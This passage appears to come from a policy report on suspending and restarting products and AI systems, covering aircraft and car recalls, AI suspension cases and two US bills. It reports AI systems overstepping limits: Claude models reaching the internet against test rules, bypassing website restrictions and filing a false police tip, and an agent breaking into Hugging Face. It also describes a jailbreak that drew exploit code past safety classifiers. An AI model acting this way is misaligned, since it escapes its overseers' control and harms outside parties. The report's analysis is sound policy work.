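Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system has also had an update of doubtful value. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in a probe of how the system performs in poor visibility. Tesla's update for the problem might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News. In March 2026 the agency moved the probe to the stage that usually precedes a recall. Checking a repair against the failures that prompted it is a minimal test, and here it raised serious doubt about the update.

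### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

The FAA did not ground the MAX. On 7 November it told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond, while Boeing worked on new software. The next month, an internal FAA analysis estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix. The agency thought the instructions would keep the risk acceptable until the fix was ready.

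An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots had followed the instructions and cut the electric power to the tail control that MCAS was moving. But the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the control by hand, and they apparently switched the power back on. The temporary remedy had left the software unchanged and relied on pilots to cope with it in an emergency. Tesla's remedy also relied heavily on people, though they had more time to react.

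Other countries grounded the MAX before the US did. On 12 March the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one the next day, after new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes were alike. The FAA had wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it, but once it was grounded, Boeing had to produce evidence that it was safe. The burden of proof shifts in the same way when the FDA puts a running drug trial on hold.

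The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had expected to finish its new software within weeks, but in June 2019 FAA pilots testing it in a simulator found that a failing microprocessor could also push the nose down, and that pilots could take too long to recover. Boeing then redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other. Engineers later found that wires to the tail ran too close together and could short-circuit. Neither problem had caused the crashes, but if the grounding had ended automatically when Boeing finished its first repair, airlines would have been flying aircraft with both problems.

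The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020 and invited comments for 45 days. On 18 November it lifted the grounding order. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its airline had to:

- install software that compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once per event and never gives it more power than the pilots have;
- install display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree;
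- separate the wires to the tail;
- adopt the revised flight-manual procedures;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also needed new training, including simulator time. The requirements covered both a design repair that was the same for every aircraft and a check that each aircraft had received it properly.

In late 2019 the FAA also took over from Boeing the job of certifying each newly built MAX as fit to fly. It let Boeing resume some of that work only in September 2025, with the two alternating weeks. Boeing employees had approved much of the original design on the FAA's behalf, and in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. Formal approval had existed before the crashes, but it was a weak safeguard while the FAA depended on Boeing for information.

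Boeing's direct costs from the grounding came to roughly 20 billion dollars, and airlines cancelled many thousands of flights. No MAX had a fatal crash in the four years after the fleet returned to service. This is good evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired fleet had lost two aircraft in less than five months, but it does not show that 20 months was the right length for the grounding. Henry and Ottaviani's warning about approvers who keep asking for more may apply to some of the later demands, but the problem found in June 2019 was serious, and nobody could have included it in a list of requirements in March.

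### The 737 MAX 9, January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them.

Alaska had already put 18 of its aircraft back into service because mechanics had recently checked their panels during routine maintenance. No one had yet settled what counted as a pass, and Alaska withdrew the aircraft within about a day because it was unclear whether those checks would satisfy the FAA.

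Boeing wrote inspection instructions and then had to revise them. The FAA would not approve the new version until airlines had tried it on 40 aircraft and reported what they found. It approved the instructions on 24 January. Mechanics had to examine each aircraft's bolts, guide tracks and fittings, tighten fasteners and correct any damage. Each aircraft could return to service as soon as it passed, and the first flew passengers on 26 January, three weeks after the accident.

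This grounding was much shorter than the one in 2019 because the fault was in how Boeing had assembled particular aircraft, so mechanics could look for it. Investigators found that four bolts were missing from the Alaska panel, apparently because workers at Boeing's factory had removed them for another repair and never put them back. The inspections did not address the problems at the factory, which the FAA dealt with separately by limiting MAX production to 38 a month, a limit it did not raise until October 2025.

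Copies of an AI model are identical, but the databases and permissions around them differ. If the broadband company's supplier had sold the same assistant to 171 companies, a leak at one of them might come from the model or from that company's own settings. If the fault was in the settings, each company could check its own and restart as soon as they passed, since making all 171 wait for the slowest would protect nobody. If the fault was in the model, all of them would need the repair before restarting.

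### Abbott's infant-formula plant, 2022

On 17 February 2022 Abbott recalled powdered infant formula from its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, and the factory stopped production. Several babies who had consumed its products had fallen ill with bacterial infections, and two had died. FDA inspectors found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill infants, in the factory, which was plainly not clean enough. But genetic tests did not match the bacteria to the available samples from the sick babies, and nobody had shown that the factory caused the illnesses.

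The Sturgis plant made perhaps a fifth of America's infant formula. The pandemic had already made formula scarce, and the closure made the shortage much worse. The retail data firm Datasembly reported that 43% of formula products were out of stock in early May and over 70% by the end of the month. A hospital in South Carolina treated four babies whose illnesses its doctors linked to the shortage. Three reacted badly to a change of formula, and one became ill from a home-made substitute.

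The FDA's inspection ended on 18 March, but Abbott and the government did not announce an agreement on the conditions for reopening until 16 May, more than eight weeks later. Under this consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, Abbott had to hire an outside expert, improve its cleaning and testing, and satisfy the FDA before restarting. It resumed production on 4 June, stopped again in mid-June when a storm flooded the factory, and restarted on 1 July. Abbott had used some of the eight weeks to make repairs, but the head of the FDA told Congress in May that the agency's response had been too slow.

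The earlier examples kept C, the weekly cost of staying off, constant, but at Sturgis it rose. In February shops still had formula on their shelves, so a week's closure caused families fairly little hardship. By May it caused a great deal, and the acceptable risk, C/H, had risen too. A restart that was too dangerous in March could have been reasonable in May, even with no new evidence about the factory. Anyone closing something essential should therefore estimate when stocks or substitutes will run out, and try to agree on restart criteria before then.

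The FDA did let Abbott release specialised formula it had been holding, case by case, for babies who urgently needed it, and the factory began with a specialised product when it reopened. For a baby who can digest only one formula, going without it may be more dangerous than a small risk of contamination. The government also lowered C by making imports easier and flying formula in from abroad. An AI authority could similarly restore a medical assistant first for clinics with no other support, or help users move to another supplier during the pause.

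### When a company certifies its own fix

These cases do not show how often each default goes wrong. They are well known because people died, shops ran out of a product or a regulator became suspicious. Few people write about a carmaker's remedy that worked, or about an obscure product that stayed off sale for months after its maker had repaired it. The cases also differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. The MAX had a far more dangerous fault than most recalled cars, so its longer wait does not show that approval is always slow. The MAX 9 returned to service in three weeks under the same agency.

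Case histories are more useful for showing how a return can fail. GM trusted a test that missed faulty batteries, and Samsung's replacement phones had a new defect. The FAA relied on pilots to compensate for bad software. At Sturgis, agreeing on the conditions for restarting took weeks that families could not easily spare.

Tesla and Waymo could send out their fixes quickly because nobody had to approve them. That speed protects people when a fix works, but if the fix fails, the harm depends on how soon someone notices. NHTSA took four and a half months to open its query into Tesla's Autopilot remedy and about a year to open its query into Waymo's.

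Slow detection greatly weakens the case for letting a company restart on its own word. In the earlier ten-week example without a test, restarting was worthwhile if the chance of a remaining fault was at most about 34%, provided someone noticed the fault within a week. That limit falls to about 12% if noticing takes four weeks, and to 5% if nobody notices in ten weeks.

An authority that accepts self-certified fixes should therefore collect, from the first day, the information it will need to check them later. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for mileage and warning counts months after the update, and investigate settings that Tesla had since changed. The broadband company could restart its assistant on the day it files its repair, provided it reports each week how many invoices the assistant sent and how many went to the wrong customer. It would also have to tell the authority before changing the repair,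 and switch the assistant off again after a single confirmed leak.

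## AI systems switched off and on again: case reports

Since 2023, regulators and developers have suspended several well-known AI systems and later allowed most of them back into service. The case with the fullest public record is the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners who work on defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers that block many requests about computer security.

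Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak. It got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials, during a call about something else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates of what followed, and news reports fill in the rest:

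- On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. Eastern Time, an order arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. By 10 p.m. the company had switched both models off for everyone.
- By 14 June senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington for talks, which had reached an impasse by 16 June.
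- On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off.
- On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

This was a default-off rule. News Times (2026) carried a Bloomberg report quoting the order, which applied "until further notice".

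The pause also cut off American customers, who could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality and had to comply at once. When the FDA limited its hold on Bluebird's sickle-cell therapy to patients under 18, doctors could apply the limit because they knew their patients' ages. A partial pause of an AI system likewise requires a reliable way to tell which users it covers, and the developer has to build that before the order arrives.

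The restart came in stages, beginning with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who is using the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick approved a list of named organisations and kept the right to change it at any time. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

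### The evidence behind the restart

Anthropic made two separate arguments for the return of Fable 5: that the jailbreak had never been very dangerous, and that it no longer worked.

Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, were tried, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) cites a company source who said the vulnerabilities were already known and patched.

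If attackers can get the same help from a model already on the market, that matters more than whether the fault has been repaired. H, the harm from restarting with the fault still present, should count only harm that the restart adds. These attackers would gain nothing from Fable 5, so H would be close to zero, and the model should be on even if the jailbreak certainly still works. The vaccine pause in April 2021 ended on similar reasoning.

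The test covered only what Amazon had found, though, and someone else might have used the same technique to get more. Administration officials thought so, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full hacking ability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The two accounts cannot both be right, and neither side appears to have published the detailed results that would settle the dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic, but it is unclear how many of them had seen Amazon's report.

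For the second argument, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and its strength as evidence depends on how Anthropic tested the classifier. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, also examined the safeguards. Its assessment is the best evidence in the case, because CAISI had no product to sell. But its view is public mainly through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, the finding is little evidence of what the repair added, and it would fit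 Anthropic's first argument at least as well as its second.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 with an unusually wide safety margin, setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the repair added to these. Two months later, Anthropic released an upgraded model, Fable 5.1. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

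An official who would be blamed for a second jailbreak, but not when the system refuses a programmer's request, has every reason to accept this kind of repair. The repair may still have been worthwhile, but whoever decides on a restart should take the lost function into account, because a system that does less than before is only partly restored.

### Promises in exchange for a restart

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

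- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help with the testing.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly tell the government and share the new safeguards for independent tests. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
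- It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Separately, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues add that he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

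Hardly any of these commitments concern the jailbreak that Amazon found, which the classifier dealt with. Most are about future models. Some may well be useful, but an authority that can keep a system off indefinitely can also ask for things that have little to do with the fault. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Another developer in the same position would not know what it would have to offer.

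### Who had to prove what

The government gave several reasons for the order, and each would call for different evidence at the end of the pause.

Lutnick gave the official reason when he wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Better checks on customers would address that risk, whereas the jailbreak called for a better safeguard. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry about who already had access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised that worry in their conversations about the order.

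Officials also complained about Anthropic's behaviour. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the company had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said that the first call gave no details and only requested that Fable 5 be taken down within 90 minutes. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. It is hard to say what evidence could resolve a complaint about attitude.

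In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the government's conclusion and its process. It said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

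The government says it did have evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this type of order did not require it. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which is an entertainment site and not the strongest source for this claim.

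The burden of proof therefore fell much more heavily on Anthropic than on the department. The department could issue the order by asserting an unacceptable risk in a letter, without showing its evidence, but to end the order Anthropic had to persuade the same department that the models were safe enough. "The ball is in Anthropic's court", Sacks wrote that weekend. The burden shifted to Boeing in much the same way after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, but the FAA eventually published the conditions for the plane's return.

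No public restart criteria existed beforehand, and none seems to have appeared during the pause. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide and when (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were then insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think impossible. Twelve days later officials accepted the promises and a safeguard that worked in over 99% of cases. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials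 to withdraw the controls.

An expiry date might have helped here, even if the government had renewed the order. Under a rule like the one Perez proposes, the order would have lapsed after ten days unless the department showed that it was still necessary. The department would have had to set out its evidence by 22 June, and Anthropic would have known what it had to answer. If the department had no evidence, users would have got the model back nine days sooner.

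The public record gives only a rough idea of how much harm the shutdown did during those days. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that one customer sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Most users probably lost much less, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was switched off and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order would have done far more damage a year later, after firms had rebuilt their work around the model.

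The lawsuit also challenged the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended a week after its customer sued.

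By early December 2026, there had been no public report of a second suspension over this jailbreak. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether the first suspension was necessary, because we would also expect no such reports if the jailbreak had never been dangerous.

### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published conditions for ChatGPT's return. On 31 March 2023 it announced an order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users the same day. A bug had recently shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages.

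On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for suspending the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. The company had to explain on its website how it used people's data and state a different legal basis for training. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or erased. Returning users would have to pass an age check.

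Some requirements on the list were not due until after the restart. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for a stronger age-verification system and until the end of September to put it into operation. The Garante had evidently decided that the simple check was enough for a restart, without waiting five months for the stronger system.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 28 days after it went offline and 16 days after the Garante published its list of requirements. OpenAI had not met every requirement as written. It said that correcting false statements about people was technically impossible for the time being, and offered to erase them instead. The Garante welcomed the changes but continued its investigation, so the restart did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would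 appeal.

Published criteria probably made this restart faster, since OpenAI knew what to build. The criteria were also easy to write, because anyone can see whether a website has a privacy notice or an objection form. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT would never again leak a conversation title. Requiring such proof would have been closer to the problem in the Fable 5 case.

Some people also got around the Italian pause. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools that disguise a user's location. People who got around the block lost less from it and were less protected by it, so both C and H were smaller than they seemed.

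### Cruise in California, 2023

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. In particular, the department said that Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video to regulators over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out what it showed.

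The suspension had no set length. The department told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide.

Cruise fixed the technical problem quickly, recalling 950 cars in early November and updating their software so that they would stay in place after this kind of collision. It returned to some roads in 2024 with human drivers, but never regained its California driverless permits. In November 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, nearly 14 months after the suspension.

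Nobody can say whether the repaired cars would have been safe, because Cruise never ran them without drivers in California again. But the case shows that a suspension that lasts until someone approves a restart can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Grok in South-East Asia

South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was much milder. On 15 February 2025, the company removed its app from Korean app stores on the recommendation of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The company acknowledged paying too little attention to Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the chatbot through the website.

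In findings published on 24 April, the commission said, among other things, that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a company in China without their consent until 10 April. The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days, with a revised privacy policy for Korea. The pause on new downloads did not protect existing users, whose text apparently continued to go to China for its first eight weeks. The pause did limit the number of people exposed, put little burden on anyone, and gave DeepSeek a reason to cooperate.

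In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X two notices, and judged that X's replies relied too heavily on users reporting the images. The regulator said Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place. X limited the editing of images of real people, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days.

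Indonesia's communications ministry conditionally lifted its block on 1 February, 22 days after the block began, once X had sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. The ministry said it could restore the block if X broke the rules again.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because two authorities dealt with the same fault in the same product at the same time. It is still hard to say which judged better. When Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in late January, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented. X applied different limits in different countries, so the result may not hold for Malaysia or Indonesia. But it is a good reason to require a test rather than accept a developer's letter, since an official with an account could have run a similar test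 in an afternoon.

### Google and Anthropic pause their own systems

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that its image generator drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, among other historical errors. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The next day, Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious about some harmless prompts. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

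The head of Google's AI laboratory expected this to take a couple of weeks, but it took 188 days. By the time Google brought the feature back on 28 August, it had moved to a new image model, Imagen 3. Paying customers got the feature first, in English. The system would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

Nobody could have stopped Google from restarting early, but it waited longer than any authority in these cases took to approve a return. The pause did Google little harm because the rest of Gemini was still working, while a second round of ridicule would have been damaging. Google bore that embarrassment itself. Most of the harm from a data leak falls on other people, so a developer may have less reason to wait after one.

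Anthropic has also paused some of its own activities, which affected its tests but left its customers unaffected. On 23 July 2026 it began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity evaluations, found signs that Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security "exit criteria" before they could return to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

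Anthropic reported more problems in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also planned stronger monitoring and more frequent reports on how its models behave, according to *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026).

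The first investigation was probably too narrow, so it would be unfair to conclude that the July repairs had failed. That investigation looked mainly at cybersecurity tests, and at least one of the actions that Anthropic reported in October, a false tip to a police website, dated from July. By early December, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had apparently not said what would have to happen before it reconnected its evaluations to the internet. The wait harms few outsiders, but a model tested only on simulated websites may behave differently on real ones, so the pause also creates a safety risk.

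### Comparing the cases

| System | Who paused it | Who decided the restart | Restart criteria | Days off | What changed | Did trouble return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | Commerce Department | None published | 19 (14 for Mythos 5 at selected organisations) | New classifier, promises to the government | No second suspension reported |
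| ChatGPT, Italy | Garante | OpenAI, under the Garante's conditions | Published on day 12 | 28 | Privacy notices, right to object, age check | No second block; fine in 2024 |
| Cruise, California | Department of Motor Vehicles | Nobody; it would have been the department | Given to Cruise | Never returned driverless | New software, new managers | Unknown |
| Gemini's images of people | Google | Google | "Extensive testing" | 188 | New image model, tighter limits | Nothing comparable reported |
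| DeepSeek's app, South Korea | DeepSeek, at the privacy commission's request | DeepSeek, after the commission's findings | Compliance with privacy law | 72 (new downloads only) | Data transfer stopped, new privacy policy | No second suspension reported |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator | The regulator | Effective safeguards | 12 | Limits on editing images of real people | Tests elsewhere still found the fault |
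| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry | The ministry | Written commitments | 22 | As in Malaysia | As in Malaysia |
| Live internet in Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic | Anthropic | None published | Over 55, apparently continuing | More monitoring | Not restarted |

Eight cases are too few to average, and like the recalls and groundings, they are included because they made the news. Most of the 241 stops that Perez found received far less attention. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the company or authority involved, both of which want the restart to look justified. The last column mostly records whether anyone reported further trouble. Apart from the Reuters tests, no independent measurement of the same fault seems to have followed any of these restarts.

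Every pause in the table that ended did so because somebody decided to bring the system back, not because a timer ran out, so the table can't show how automatic resumption would have worked. Operators probably do use timers for small, routine stops, such as a chatbot switching itself off for ten minutes, but those stops don't make the news.

The length of a pause seems to have had little to do with how long the repair took. Cruise changed its software in about two weeks but never returned. Anthropic had to find a new safeguard for a problem that nobody can fully solve, yet it returned in less than three weeks. The authorities' opinion of each company may have mattered as much. California's regulators believed that Cruise had hidden part of a video from them, and officials in Washington said that Anthropic had not taken them seriously.

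Distrust can justify a stricter restart. If a company has concealed evidence once, its own test results are less reliable, and the authority should ask for independent ones, a requirement the company can meet. Resentment about how a company behaved on the telephone is different, because no test can resolve it, and customers go without the system while it lasts. If the behaviour deserves a penalty, a fine would fall on the company rather than its customers.

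## What laws, bills and company policies say about restarting AI

Two bills in Congress have nearly opposite rules for restarting an AI model that the government has shut down. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown would last until the government chose to end it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shutdown would expire unless the government gave a new justification for it. The EU AI Act, which is already law, leaves most of the decision about restarting to national authorities.

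| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act, national order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may suspend | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | National market surveillance authority |
| When the suspension ends | No date | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless renewed | No date |
| What silence means | The company's petition fails | The order lapses on its date | The order stands if no other authority objects within three months |
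| Who must prove what | Secretary must determine that an incident occurred; no rule on proving a repair | Secretary must support the order at a hearing, and find the risk again to renew it | Authority must find a breach or a risk; company must correct it |
| Restart criteria | None | Stated in each order | Mainly compliance with the Act |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, which would be very fast for a bill at that stage.

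As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from blocking one account to shutting down the whole system. A company that defied it could be penalized up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to petition and the Secretary has five days to answer, so the petition will be decided within a week. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

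These deadlines suit a company that thinks the order was a mistake, but they are too short for one that accepts the order and tries to repair its system. Few developers could find a serious fault in 48 hours, let alone fix it. A company that finishes its repair on day 20 has no procedure under the bill for requesting a restart, and the Secretary has no duty to consider a request. The court might not consider the repair either, because courts usually review an agency's decision on the evidence the agency had at the time.

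The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but the bill sets no criteria for doing so. It requires an audit after a shutdown to check that the company has switched the system off. Congress could fix much of this by letting a company petition again whenever it has new evidence and setting a deadline for the answer.

Other parts of the bill would make a later restart easier. The company would have to preserve its operating records and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so investigators could still examine the system as it was when it failed. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version, which would make a longer pause less disruptive.

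### Whether the bill would have covered Fable 5

The June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would not have been a covered incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- **Interference with a shutdown.** Anthropic switched off both models within hours, and nobody reported that they resisted.
- **Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.** There were no reports of anything close to this.
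- **Concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.** Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards, but there is no sign that the model hid anything.
- **Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.** This is the government's best argument. A jailbroken model does what a user wants against its developer's instructions, and one of the bill's examples is disobeying a developer in a "high-stakes context".

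But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which probably describes what Amazon's researchers were doing. The Secretary would have needed evidence that someone had used the jailbreak outside a test. The Kill Switch Act also requires an incident that has already happened, whereas the Commerce Department's order was about what foreign military intelligence services might do with the models.

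The bill might not have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Both models came out in June 2026, so on a literal reading they had earned nothing in 2025. On that reading, no new model would be covered until the January after its release, even though people know least about the faults of new models. The Secretary might avoid this by treating all Claude models as one technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would determine which companies and models the bill covers, so the agency could also issue a rule that covers new models.

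A similar doubt applies to the incident that prompted the bill. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that a test is over once the agent is inside another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment gives that reply some support.

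### Orders that lapse: the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and referrals to two committees. Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November, but no revised bill had appeared by the end of the month.

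Under the bill as introduced, a suspension goes through up to four stages.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The developer gets to see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has the burden of proof.
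3. **Final order.** This requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days.
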